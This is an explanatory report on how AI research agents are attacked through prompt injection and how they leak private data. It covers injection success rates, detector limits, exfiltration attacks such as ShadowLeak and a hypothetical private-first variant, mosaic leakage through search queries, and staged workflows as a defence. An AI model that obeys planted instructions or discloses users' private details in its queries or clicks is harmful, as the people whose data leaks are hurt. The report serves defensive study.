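Newer models do much better on their developers' tests. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, which come through outside content and are the kind research agents mostly face (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About 2.9% of these attacks got past the model. For direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, OpenAI reported 99.99% resistance.

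An earlier model showed a similar gap between direct and indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% against direct attacks and 3.77% against indirect ones. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI trained through self-play and rewarded for finding weaknesses. TechRepublic notes that these rates are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in actual use.

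Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 against adaptive attackers on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The attacks had a success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that reviewed Fable 5's system card (the safety report published with a model). Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on an outside benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. But it describes the model's overall resistance to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, so the improvement in coding may not carry over to other work.

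An outside test, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, gives less reassuring results. Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the 21 models in the original comparison. The test takes realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adds attacks modelled on ones PromptArmor's researchers have found in real products. The attacker's goals include data theft, ransomware and tampering with systems.

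The table puts these results next to an older one for Claude Opus 4.6, which shows the effect of repeated attempts.

| Model | Test | Attack success | Attacker's method and tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, coding | 0.41% | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks | 2.87% | Overall rate |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks | 3.77% | Average over attempts |
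| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierBreach | 2.4% | Generated test cases, k=5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierBreach | 7.6% | Generated test cases, k=5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierBreach | 10.0% | Generated test cases, k=5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | FrontierBreach | 33.3% | Generated test cases, k=5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | FrontierBreach | 50.0% | Generated test cases, k=5 |
| Grok 4.5 | FrontierBreach | 91.4% | Generated test cases, k=5 |
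| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, operating a graphical interface | 17.8%, rising to 78.6% | One attempt, rising to 200 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 3.77% in OpenAI's test and 33.3% in PromptArmor's. The tests differ in their tasks, attacks and goals, so neither result refutes the other. Each company also has an interest in its result. OpenAI sells the model, while PromptArmor sells security services and advertises that its attacks succeed more often than those in other benchmarks.

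The scores on PromptArmor's leaderboard are labeled "k=5", which refers to five tries, but the note beside them does not define the label further. A score of 10% means a success rate of about 2% per try if a case counts as a success when any of five independent tries works, or 10% per try if the score is an average over tries. This ambiguity affects comparisons with other tests but not the ranking within the leaderboard, though the order of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is uncertain because their margins of error overlap.

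A newer model can be less safe than its predecessor. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro failed in 50.0% of cases, compared with 31.4% for Kimi K3. A company that replaces the model in its research agent could therefore make the agent easier to attack, even if the new model does better research.

### How small rates add up

A rate of 1% per attempt sounds low, but attackers can usually try again. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

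1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 39% after 50 attempts and about 95% after 300. At the 2.87% rate that OpenAI's test implies for GPT-6 Sol, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after 24 attempts.

An attacker who would accept any company's customer list can spread fifty attempts across fifty companies, either by emailing each one once or by putting the malicious text on a web page that their agents visit. The attacker then has a 39% chance of getting at least one list, while each company still faces a 1% risk.

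The formula fails when attempts are not independent. VentureBeat, citing the model's system card, reports that attacks on a Claude Opus 4.6 agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, about 86% of attacks would have succeeded within ten tries, and practically all within 200. The actual rate after 200 was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

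This is probably because the 17.8% average combined situations in which the attack worked easily with others in which it hardly ever worked and repeated attempts achieve little. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. Resending a text that always fails likewise gains an attacker nothing, whatever number of attempts the formula gives.

Later attempts can also be less effective if a defender notices the first one and blocks the sender. But an attacker who learns from each failure, as Radware did in improving its ShadowLeak email, can do better than the formula predicts. The formula is mainly useful for showing why a small success rate shouldn't be treated as zero. The actual total depends on who is attacking and what they can observe.

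### Can a detector screen the text first?

Another option is to check incoming text before the agent acts on it. A detector, often a second language model, classifies each page or email as harmless or as an attempted injection. OpenAI doubts that this can stop well-developed attacks, because it sees recognising them as equivalent to recognising a lie, often without the information needed to do so. For example, an email might say that the company requires staff records to go through a certain compliance service. The detector would need information on whether this service exists and whether the company uses it.

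Rahman and Kim's results support a more favourable view of detection, at least for attacks the detector is told to look for. They asked GPT-4o mini to decide whether a page contained instructions to disclose, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 pages with reworded attacks and none of the clean pages. When GPT-4o mini was the agent, it had leaked the secret in 62.5% of trials with those attacks, so it often followed attacks that it could recognise when asked to check for them.

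The researchers described the relevant behaviours in the detector's instructions, and they call its perfect score an upper bound. Such instructions can be fragile. When the researchers used the agent's own policy to tell GPT-4o not to sign, encode, log or transmit the token "in any form", the reworded attacks stopped working. Without those three words, but with the behaviours still listed, the attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time.

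An attacker who knows about a detector can also write text to deceive it. Rahman and Kim did not test this, but they note that adaptive attackers have defeated detectors in earlier work. In PromptArmor's attack on a sales system, the detector missed the malicious form.

False alarms are also a problem for research agents because these agents read so many pages. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages, an agent that read 300 would lose three on average. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce these losses but let more attacks through. A detector can still be worthwhile because it catches careless attempts and forces an attacker to get past two models. But its score against known attacks doesn't set a firm limit on how often private data will leak.

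### Attempts and known thefts

In their survey, Nestaas and colleagues found planted instructions already on the public web, but this does not show that anybody lost data. Whoever wrote the instructions may have wanted a favourable summary or a joke at the expense of chatbots, and an agent with access to private records may never have opened the pages.

OpenAI provides more direct evidence of interest in data theft. It reports that the attacks it sees against ChatGPT most often try to make the assistant send a secret from a conversation to a third party. OpenAI does not say how many of these attacks came from criminals and how many from security researchers.

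Evidence of actual thefts is weaker. Researchers carried out the attacks on ChatGPT and Notion described in the previous section, and Radware said it had not seen anyone exploit ShadowLeak. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average, but that figure does not show how many breaches occurred or whether any involved a research agent that combined web search with private data.

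The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that attackers have not succeeded, because an attack like ShadowLeak leaves the victim little to notice. A company that later learned a competitor had its customer list might have no reason to suspect a research agent it had run months earlier.

The risk to a particular company therefore depends heavily on how often its agents come across text designed to steal data, which tests of models cannot measure. Suppose this happens in one run in 1,000 and the text works 3% of the time. A company with 1,000 runs a day would then lose data about once a month. If its agents came across such text in only one run in a million, it would lose data about once every 90 years.

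## Can the agent leak private data when nobody attacks it?

A research agent can leak private data without an attack, because it uses what it has read to write better searches, and private facts can end up in those queries. Suppose the sales agent reads in a customer record that a company wants to replace its payroll software, and then searches for the company's name and "payroll software problems". The search is sensible, and the salesperson might have run it too. But it gives a hint about the customer's plans to the search provider and anyone else who can read the query on its way, such as the operator of a proxy or a logging service.

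Microsoft describes this behaviour in its documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files and search the web through Bing. In one example, a user asks for a summary of an internal strategy document on clean energy and asks whether a company called Fabrikam has announced a similar approach. Copilot searches for "Fabrikam clean energy policy announcements", which sends Bing the document's main theme but not the document itself. In another example, a user asks what a colleague decided about shipping a product. Copilot sends Bing the colleague's name and the subject of the decision, although the web has no relevant information.

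Microsoft removes user and company identifiers from these queries and promises not to use the queries for advertising or for training foundation models. Administrators can audit the queries or turn web search off. However, the data protection addendum covering Copilot's prompts and responses does not apply to the search queries, nor do Microsoft's commitments on US health-privacy law and keeping data within the EU. A phrase from a document can therefore lose some of its legal protection when Copilot puts it into a search.

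Queries can also reach people who were never meant to see them. TechSpot reported on a 2025 fault, not caused by an attacker, that made ChatGPT prompts appear in website owners' search statistics.

### Three searches and a growth figure

A single web query may reveal little, but an outsider who reads several can infer a fact that none of them states. This is called mosaic leakage, after the "mosaic effect" in intelligence analysis, where unclassified details together reveal a classified one. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examines a related problem, in which the agent itself combines harmless results from several tools into a sensitive conclusion.

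Gurung and colleagues illustrate this with Lee's Market, a fictional grocery chain. A private document records that its online traffic grew by 15% in 2020. The agent has to find this figure and then use it to answer a question about a public web page, such as "In which year was Instagram's content share 15%?" The first two of its three web searches are for Lee's Market's traffic growth in 2020, and the third, for the follow-up question, contains the figure 15%.

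An observer who sees all three searches can guess that the agent moved on because it had found Lee's Market's growth figure, and that the figure was 15%. The third search alone would not connect the figure to Lee's Market. The first two searches were pointless, since the answer was in a private document.

### How MosaicLeaks measures leakage

Gurung and colleagues built MosaicLeaks, a benchmark of 1,001 question chains in which later questions depend on earlier answers. Of the chains, 790 mix private and web documents, 207 use only private documents and 4 use only the web. The private documents belong to three synthetic companies. An agent solves a chain only if it answers every question correctly.

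A second language model plays the observer. It sees all the agent's web queries in order, but not the private documents, the agent's reasoning or its answers. The researchers measure three levels of leakage:

- **Intent leakage:** the observer can work out which questions the agent is researching.
- **Answer leakage:** the observer can answer a question about the private documents when given that question, for example how much Lee's Market's traffic grew in 2020.
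- **Full-information leakage:** the observer can state a true private fact without any such question to guide it.

The main figure, "privacy leakage", is the share of runs in which the observer gets at least one private answer or fact fully or partly right. It excludes intent leakage. The separate figures for answers and facts include only full matches.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, on 344 chains about a company the researchers kept out of training.

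| Version of the agent | Chains solved | Privacy leakage | Intent | Answer | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7% | 34.0% | 51.1% | 18.7% | 11.7% |
| With a privacy instruction | 44.5% | 25.5% | 39.1% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Trained for task success only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 63.5% | 28.5% | 17.1% |
| Privacy-aware training | 58.1% | 6.5% | 24.2% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| Privacy-aware training and removal of all names | 52.6% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

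The privacy instruction warned the model that its web queries could leak. It seems to have worked mainly by reducing the number of web queries per chain from 3.8 to 3.2, without much change in their content. Fewer searches would also explain why the model solved fewer chains.

The same instruction had different effects on other models. Leakage fell from 9.7% to 1.9% for Gemma4-31B-IT but stayed at about 40% for StepFun-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-20B leaked less and solved more chains. A developer who relies on such an instruction would need to test it on the model they use.

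Training for task success increased leakage because the model learned to search more. It made 7.4 web queries per chain, almost twice as many as before, so the observer had more queries from which to infer private data. But high task success doesn't require this much leakage. Of the six untrained models in the main comparison, Gemma4-31B-IT solved the most chains (63.6%) and leaked the least.

A low leakage rate can also mean that an agent barely functions. The researchers used the much smaller Gemma-3-4B-IT in a separate training experiment. Before training, it leaked in only 0.7% of runs, but it averaged 0.3 web queries per chain and solved 7.4% of the chains.

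### How the privacy-aware training works

The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn a high numerical reward. Gurung and colleagues reward individual steps instead of only the final answer. When the agent plans its searches, it earns 1.25 points for retrieving the document that contains the answer, 1 point for not searching again once it has that document, and 0.25 points for searching the right kind of source but not finding the document. It also earns 1 point for choosing the right document to read.

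The privacy part subtracts points for revealing searches. A full check by a large model would be too expensive during training, so the researchers trained a small classifier on 26,734 examples that a larger model had judged. The classifier estimates the probability, P, that a set of queries leaks private information. Each time the agent sends a new batch of queries, the training calculates two costs:

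direct cost = max(0, P(new batch) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(new and earlier batches) − max(P(earlier batches), 0.5))

The direct cost applies to a batch that leaks by itself. The mosaic cost measures how much the new batch adds to what an observer could already infer from the searches for the current question and the previous one. The penalty is the larger of the two costs.

Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.4 to the first two Lee's Market searches together, 0.2 to the third alone, and 0.9 to all three together. The third search has no direct cost, because 0.2 is below the threshold of 0.5. Its mosaic cost is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the training discourages it even though it would pass if checked alone.

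Using both penalties reduced leakage to 6.5%, compared with 15.1% with only the direct penalty and 14.5% with only the penalty for the effect of combining batches. There was no clear difference in task success.

The trained model worded its web queries differently. The share of queries that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%. The model still made more web queries than the original model, at 5.1 per chain, and answered 66.3% of the web questions correctly, about the same as the model trained only for task success.

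In one chain, the original model searched for security firms that reported 20% of new internet domains as malicious. The privacy-aware model searched for firms that monitor new domains and flag malicious ones, and still found the answer. But in an earlier query it had named the company and mentioned the company's security policy, and the observer partly recovered a private fact.

### Removing names before the search goes out

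A filter can also edit queries after the model writes them. Gurung and colleagues tested two filters that use ordinary software to recognise names, dates, figures and similar items. One removes the company's name and any of these items that the agent has already seen in private documents. The other removes all of these items from every web query.

Without any training, the narrower filter cut the original model's leakage from 34.0% to 11.6%, and the model solved as many chains as before. Combining the filter with privacy-aware training reduced leakage to 2.0%, with 57.5% of chains solved. The broader filter reduced the trained model's leakage to 1.1%, but the share of chains solved fell to 52.6%, presumably because some searches need the names it removes. The result for the narrower filter alone may be more useful in practice, because a company that rents a model and cannot retrain it could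 still use that filter.

### What a better observer could learn

The main results depend on StepFun-3.5-Flash, which played the observer, judged its guesses and supplied the labels for the privacy classifier. Gurung and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation on 100 chains with Claude Opus 4.7 as both observer and judge. It found more leakage everywhere but put the three versions in the same order:

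| Version of the agent | Leakage found by StepFun-3.5-Flash | Leakage found by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.3% | 52.0% |
| Trained for task success only | 49.7% | 75.7% |
| Privacy-aware training | 7.3% | 14.3% |

The gap was much larger for intent leakage. With the privacy-aware model, StepFun-3.5-Flash worked out the research questions in 19.0% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 75.7%. Some of this gap may come from more generous judging, because the two models agreed only loosely on intent scores. Still, the training seems to hide private facts much better than it hides what the company is interested in. A company considering an acquisition may need to keep that interest secret.

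Two design choices raise the measured leakage, so the percentages are not estimates for an ordinary office. When generating the web questions, Gurung and colleagues encouraged ones that would draw private values into searches and discarded those for which trial searches didn't contain the earlier answer. The observer also saw every query from a single task, without other users' queries mixed in.

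The test could also understate leakage. The privacy-aware model protects facts partly by leaving out the company's name, but a search provider that bills the company for each query already knows the name, and the test does not cover such an observer.

The training result also needs confirmation on larger models. The researchers trained only three models, each with at most 7 billion parameters, and ran each kind of training once per model. All three models leaked far less after privacy-aware training than after training for task success alone, and they solved about as many chains or more.

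### What the operators of other tools can infer

Like search providers, the operators of MCP servers receive an agent's requests. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, examined what these operators could learn about a user from ordinary tool calls. They created 1,000 synthetic people, gave an agent four tasks for each (travel, health, shopping and career learning), and recorded 67,950 calls to real tools. They then used a language model to guess 17 attributes of each person from the calls.

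A model that guessed people's personal attributes from the agent's calls was right 26.25% of the time, compared with 17.97% when it saw no calls. Its accuracy rose to 32.77% when it could link all four of a person's tasks. Most of the information came from what the agent put into its requests. The guesses covered sensitive attributes such as religious belief, but the model almost never recovered exact identifiers, getting only 35 of 16,000 right. The leak from any one task is modest, but it grows when a single operator can connect a user's sessions.

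### What the network reveals without the queries

Encryption hides the text of queries and pages from an internet provider, but usually not the names of the sites a computer contacts. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an observer could infer from those names and the timing of visits when an agent runs on the user's own computer or network. Such an agent stands out because it contacts many sites in a short time. GPT Researcher, one of the agents tested, visited an average of 65 to 78 sites per question, depending on the question set.

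The attack needs no access to the victim's agent. The observer runs a similar agent on other questions and records which sites it visits. The observer then gives a language model five of these questions with their lists of sites, plus the victim's list, and has it guess the victim's question.

The researchers scored each guess from 0 to 1 on several kinds of similarity. In the main test, guesses scored 0.77 for describing the same kind of task and 0.735 for needing the same kind of source, but only 0.52 for matching the exact subject. The claim in the paper's summary that the attack recovers "over 73%" of a prompt's functional and domain knowledge refers to these similarity scores, and doesn't mean that the observer reconstructed 73% of the questions. On another set of questions, the task and source scores were around 0.6.

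Repeated use reveals more about a user. Jeong and colleagues simulated a week of research for 35 synthetic people and tried to infer 32 traits of each. They typically inferred 12 to 14 traits with high accuracy, and up to 19. Health insurance, veteran status and employment were among the easiest to infer. The researchers had worked five traits into each person's questions, so real users might reveal less. However, the researchers also inferred many of the other traits moderately well.

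Visiting fewer sites reduces the leak. When the researchers kept only 10% of the sites, the task score fell from 0.77 to 0.61, and a language model rated the resulting reports almost the same as before. Running five decoy questions alongside the real one lowered the score to 0.565, but the agent had to research the decoys too. Jeong and colleagues regard a VPN or an anonymity network as the only robust protection, though a VPN's operator can see the same traffic.

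With a hosted agent such as ChatGPT, the vendor's servers visit the sites, so the user's internet provider sees only encrypted traffic to the vendor. Even this traffic reveals some information. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which observers identified the agent in use with a score of 0.866 out of 1, and used the lengths of the encrypted pieces to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%. If a response quotes a private record, an observer might recover the topic and some of the text.

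### Leaks through clicks

An agent that operates websites can also disclose information through what it clicks. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave shopping agents 180 tasks on Amazon and eBay. Each task came with personal background, only some of it relevant. For example, a user who wants affordable glucose test strips might also mention a recent divorce. The agent can reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on a product for divorce parties, and the site can log both.

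Across 1,080 runs with two agent frameworks and three OpenAI models, every combination overshared. Roh and colleagues report that clicks and other actions revealed five times as much as typed text, but that ratio covers only direct disclosures of irrelevant information by GPT-4o on Amazon with the Browser-Use framework (905 through actions, 182 through text). When an observer had to infer the information, text was the larger source, with 325 cases against 45. With both kinds counted, actions revealed a little under twice as much as text. On eBay, the same agent made more direct disclosures through text than through actions. The ratio therefore varies with the site and the kind of disclosure, but a filter on typed text alone would still miss a lot.

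Telling the model to avoid irrelevant information increased its oversharing rate from 58.9% to 86.0% in a small trial with 13 synthetic users. Roh and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have drawn the model's attention to the details it was meant to ignore.

Removing the irrelevant details before the agent started worked much better. The agent had nothing irrelevant to disclose, and task success usually improved too, by up to 17.9 percentage points. The models in this study are old, and research agents that only search and open pages have fewer ways to leak data through actions. But removing irrelevant records first also keeps them out of these agents' queries, because an agent cannot reveal a record it has not read.

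### Why resistance to prompt injection does not help

Defences against prompt injection try to stop an agent from following an outsider's instructions, but these leaks involve no such instructions. A detector that screens incoming pages has nothing to find, and a model that obeys only its user will still write the revealing search, because the search serves the user's request. Even if a company limited its agent to web pages it had checked for planted text, the search provider would still receive every query.

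Checking the outgoing queries is more relevant, but checking them one at a time can miss a mosaic leak. A person approving the third Lee's Market search would see what looks like a harmless question with a percentage in it. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) identify inference from combined pieces of information and inference across sessions as the two risks with the least protection.

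Finishing the web research before opening private records avoids this problem for those records, because the agent does not know their contents when it searches. It does not hide the web research itself. Jeong and colleagues point out that isolation can reduce prompt injection and data theft, but an isolated agent still has to contact the sites it reads.

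## How does a staged workflow reduce the exposure?

A staged workflow splits the research into separate runs, so that no run has both web access and private data. OpenAI recommends this to developers who handle sensitive data. The first call to the model collects public information with web search and has no private connector. The second call has the private connector but no web search.

OpenAI presents staging as one of several precautions and doesn't report testing it. The wording of this advice was the same in April, June and late August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the two deep research models that the guide names shut down on July 23, so a developer who copies its sample code has to substitute a newer model. The staging advice still applies because it concerns the tools each call has, not the model.

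### Setting up the two runs

OpenAI describes the two calls in a few sentences. In practice, a developer would need roughly these steps, with the first run as the "web stage" and the second as the "private stage":

1. Someone writes a task for the web stage without drawing on the private data.
2. The web stage starts with this task, the developer's general instructions and the web search tool. It has no connectors, uploaded files or saved memories.
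3. The agent searches, opens pages and writes a report with citations. The developer's software saves the report as the hand-off, which is the material that passes to the next stage.
4. The private stage starts with an empty context. The software adds the user's full question, the hand-off and a connector to the private data. The agent has no web search and no other tool that contacts an outsider.
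5. The agent reads the private records, combines them with the hand-off and writes the final report.

The first step, turning the user's request into a task for the web stage, can easily expose private data. In ChatGPT, an intermediate model asks clarifying questions and rewrites the request before deep research begins. Developers who call the model directly have to build this step themselves, and OpenAI's sample instructions tell the rewriting model to include all details from the user. That probably improves the research, but in a staged workflow it would copy any private fact the user mentioned into the web stage's task. A developer could avoid this by asking the user for a separate public question, or by showing the user the rewritten task before the web stage starts.

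Private data can also enter the workflow through uploaded files. By default, ChatGPT's deep research can use both the public web and any files the user uploads, according to OpenAI. A user who attaches a confidential contract therefore combines web access with private data, even without connecting an app.

For the private stage, OpenAI gives sample code for a call that looks for what a company's notes on lost sales opportunities have in common. The call's only tool is the company's own MCP server. Without the search tool, the model cannot search the web, even if the prompt includes a request or a planted instruction to do so. Developers can also give the model a tool that runs code for analysis, but in the private stage they would have to make sure that this code cannot reach the internet.

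The developer can check afterwards what the web stage sent out, because the output of the call lists every search and every page the agent opened.

### Why the private data stays out of the queries

Let P be the private data, T the text of the web stage's task, and Q everything the web stage sends out, including search queries and web addresses. The agent chooses Q on the basis of the task, the pages it reads and some randomness in the model. It has no access to P, so

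I(P; Q | T) = 0

I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "given". Someone who already knows the task text therefore learns nothing more about the private data from the queries.

If you replaced a customer's record with a different one and repeated the web stage with the same task, web pages and random choices, the agent would send the same queries. Computer scientists call this property non-interference. A combined run lacks it because a different record could lead to different queries.

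The equation treats the contents of the web, W, as known to the observer, so the strict version is I(P; Q | T, W) = 0. Suppose a customer publicly advertises for payroll staff. The agent might find the advertisement and search for payroll software, and an observer might correctly guess that the customer's private record mentions payroll. The observer could have made that guess from the advertisement alone, without the agent.

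The equation places no limit on what the task itself reveals. A task that contained the entire customer record would satisfy it, because the queries could add nothing to what the task already gave away. This is why someone has to write the task without drawing on the private data. For a fixed state of the web, a standard result called the data-processing inequality then gives

I(P; Q) ≤ I(P; T)

In a staged run, the queries can reveal no more about the private data than the task does. Suppose a record places a customer's budget in one of eight equally likely bands, which is 3 bits of information. In a combined run, a single query that names the band reveals all 3 bits. In a staged run whose task has no connection to the budget, all eight bands remain equally likely to an observer who reads every query.

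During the private stage, the agent's context contains private data and may also contain text planted by an attacker. The data is protected because none of the agent's tools sends anything to an outsider. Its queries go to the company's own server, which already has the data. Even if the agent followed a planted instruction, it would have no way to deliver the data to the attacker.

The web stage lacks private data and the private stage cannot communicate externally, so each is missing one part of Willison's trifecta. Both protections depend on the software around the model enforcing the separation, not on the model refusing planted instructions, so the attack success rates from earlier tests do not affect the argument.

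Staging also leaves the agent more freedom than some other structural defences. Luo and colleagues point out that defences that control privileges and information flow rely on the system fixing its sequence of actions before it reads any data, whereas research plans depend on what the agent reads. Staging fixes only the tools available in each run. The agent can still follow up on what it finds on the web during the web stage, and move between private records during the private stage. It can no longer search the web because of something in a private record.

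### Why the web stage has to come first

Reversing the order can leak private data, even though each run still has only one kind of access. If one agent reads the private data and writes notes, and a second agent takes those notes to the web, the second agent's queries can reveal anything about the private data that the notes contain. A yes-or-no note can reveal at most 1 bit, but a paragraph about a customer could contain everything a competitor wants to know.

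An attacker could also exploit the notes. In a private-first version of ShadowLeak, the malicious email could tell the first agent to write the employee's details into its notes, along with a web address for looking them up. The second agent could then open that address with the details attached. The attacker would receive the data even though no single run had access to both the mailbox and the browser.

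OpenAI suggests that developers who connect the private data first consider using a monitor or filter to check later web searches. Its sample monitor is a language model that receives one tool call and returns "block" or "allow" with a reason of three to seven words.

Such a monitor again relies on a model's judgement, which staging was meant to avoid. The sample version also does not receive the private records or the earlier searches, so it could easily miss a mosaic leak like the one in the Lee's Market example.

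| Order | Can private data affect a web query? | Can planted web text reach a run with private data? | What protects the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web first, then private | Only through the task text | Yes, through the hand-off | The web stage has no private data, and the private stage has no route out |
| Private first, then web | Yes, through the notes | Yes, because the web run has the notes | A check on the notes or queries |
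| Both in one run | Yes, directly | Yes, directly | The model's resistance and any check on its requests |

The order still matters after the final report. If the user turns web search back on in the same conversation to ask a follow-up question, the agent again has both private data and a way to send it out.

Web-first research works well when the public part of a question does not depend on the private part. Gurung and colleagues found this largely true of DRBench, an earlier set of business research tasks that supplied their company documents. One of its questions asks how Lee's Market could use FSMA 204, a US food-tracing rule, to improve food safety and customer trust. An agent can research the rule first and read the company's documents afterwards. Gurung and colleagues thought such tasks made privacy leaks artificially unlikely, so they wrote questions in which the web search depends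 on a private answer. A simple staged workflow cannot handle these questions because it finishes the web search before reading any private documents.

### The sales lead in two stages

The attack on OpenAI's sales agent worked because the agent had already fetched a customer record when it came across the attacker's page. In a staged version, the salesperson might write this task for the web stage: "Describe Acme Corp's business, engineering team and valuation." The private stage would then open the record of the contact, Jane Doe.

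| Stage | What the agent sends | Who receives it | What enters the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | "Acme Corp engineering team" | The search provider | Results that include the attacker's text |
| Web | "Acme Corp valuation" and anything the attacker's text makes the agent add | The search provider | Further results |
| Private | The record's identifier | The company's own MCP server | Jane Doe's name, email address and other details |

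The attacker's text still includes a request for the customer record, but the web stage doesn't have that record. An agent that obeyed could send out only the task, the developer's instructions and what it had read on the web, so the developer should keep secrets out of the instructions too.

The agent might copy the attacker's text into the hand-off, where the private stage would read it next to Jane Doe's record. If the agent then tried to add the record to a web search, it would fail because the private stage has no search tool. The agent could send the record only to the company's server.

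Naming Acme Corp in the web stage reveals some private data, since the salesperson chose the company because it is in the sales database. The search provider could learn that someone is interested in Acme Corp, and if it bills the seller for each query, it also knows who is searching. A single search reveals little, since many people might look up the company. But if the seller ran a web stage for every company in its database through the same search account, the provider could reconstruct the list of sales leads.

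The salesperson can reduce this disclosure by asking about Acme Corp's industry instead, though the results will be less specific. They could also research Acme Corp along with 19 similar companies that are not leads. If the web stage treats all 20 alike, the provider cannot tell from the queries which one is the lead, but the research costs about 20 times as much.

Staging can also make the report less useful. Suppose the record mentions that Acme Corp wants to replace its payroll software. A combined agent could search for public complaints about the current product, but a staged agent can't, because it reads the record only after losing web access.

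### Which of the known attacks would staging stop?

The table applies the argument to the attacks described earlier, and adds EchoLeak and AgentFlayer. Radware contrasts these two with ShadowLeak because they leaked data when the user's screen displayed content such as an image. The answers are inferred from how each attack worked, not from tests on a staged agent.

| Attack | Would staging stop the theft? | Reason |
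|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sales agent (hypothetical) | Yes | The web stage has no customer record |
| Rall and colleagues | Yes | The web stage cannot look up the project secret |
| ShadowLeak | Yes | The private stage can read the email but cannot open the attacker's address |
| ZombieAgent | Yes, if the stages share no memory | The private stage cannot open the ready-made addresses |
| Notion 3.0 | Yes | The private stage has no search tool that could open the address |
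| Rehberger's test | Only if the private stage also excludes outside servers | The data left through a connected MCP server |
| OpenAI's hostile server (hypothetical) | Only if the private stage also excludes outside servers | The server that planted the text also received the data |
| EchoLeak and AgentFlayer | Only if the application does not load outside content | The data left when the application displayed the answer |
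| PromptArmor's sales system | No, unless it loses its email tool | The system needed to send email to do its work |

In the first two attacks, the planted text came from a web page, and staging would keep the private data away from the agent that read it. In ShadowLeak, the planted text arrived by email, so the agent in the private stage would still read it alongside the employee's details. Staging would prevent this theft only because the private stage has no browser, and the email could still influence the final report. Radware lists calendar invitations, shared documents, chat messages and customer records as other private sources where an outsider could plant text.

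The user in the ShadowLeak test had asked for research on that day's emails, which probably required no web search. For such a request, the developer could skip the web stage and remove the browser without making the answer worse.

Rehberger's test and the hostile server show that blocking web access is not enough for the private stage, because data can also leave through a connected server. The stage therefore also needs the precaution OpenAI recommends separately, connecting only trusted MCP servers, which would close this gap.

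PromptArmor's attack shows that dividing work among agents does not by itself make a workflow staged. The system it targeted used three agents, but the last one still had everything the attack required: text from the enquiry form, private contacts and the ability to send email.

### Experiments with similar designs

The evidence for staging is indirect and rests on the design of the workflow. A direct test would give a combined agent and a staged one the same questions and attacks, then compare how much private data each leaked and how good their reports were. There does not seem to be a published test of this kind for web search and private data.

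The closest experiment, in Cheng and Tsao's *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), is on email. It used attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft competition in which participants tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. Of 22,899 different attacks on a single agent based on gpt-5-mini, 649 succeeded. Cheng and Tsao then tried these 649 attacks on three other designs.

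In the two-agent designs, a reader agent sees the emails but can only save a summary. A second agent sees the summary but not the emails, and can send messages. Some designs also require the summary to follow a fixed structure, with fields for the sender, subject, content and action items.

| Design | Successful attacks (of 649) |
|---|---|
| One agent | 649 |
| One agent with a structured summary | 92 (14.2%) |
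| Two agents | 2 (0.3%) |
| Two agents with a structured summary | 0 |

Splitting the tools between two agents helped far more than changing the format. In the scenario where the attacker also wanted a budget figure, 173 attacks had succeeded against the single agent. Of these, 49 also succeeded against the single agent with a structured summary, but none succeeded against either of the two-agent designs.

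The single agent's figure is 649 because Cheng and Tsao kept only attacks that had already worked. Models vary in their responses, so some of these attacks would probably have failed on a second try even without a defence. The comparison therefore overstates the benefit of the other designs by an unknown amount. Also, none of the attacks was written to work after being summarised.

Material from the attacks still reached 63.7% of the structured summaries. The second agent could also still send email, so its safety depended partly on how it reacted to that material. The private stage of a staged workflow has no email tool, so it should offer stronger protection against data theft than this experiment measured, even if the hand-off contains just as much planted text.

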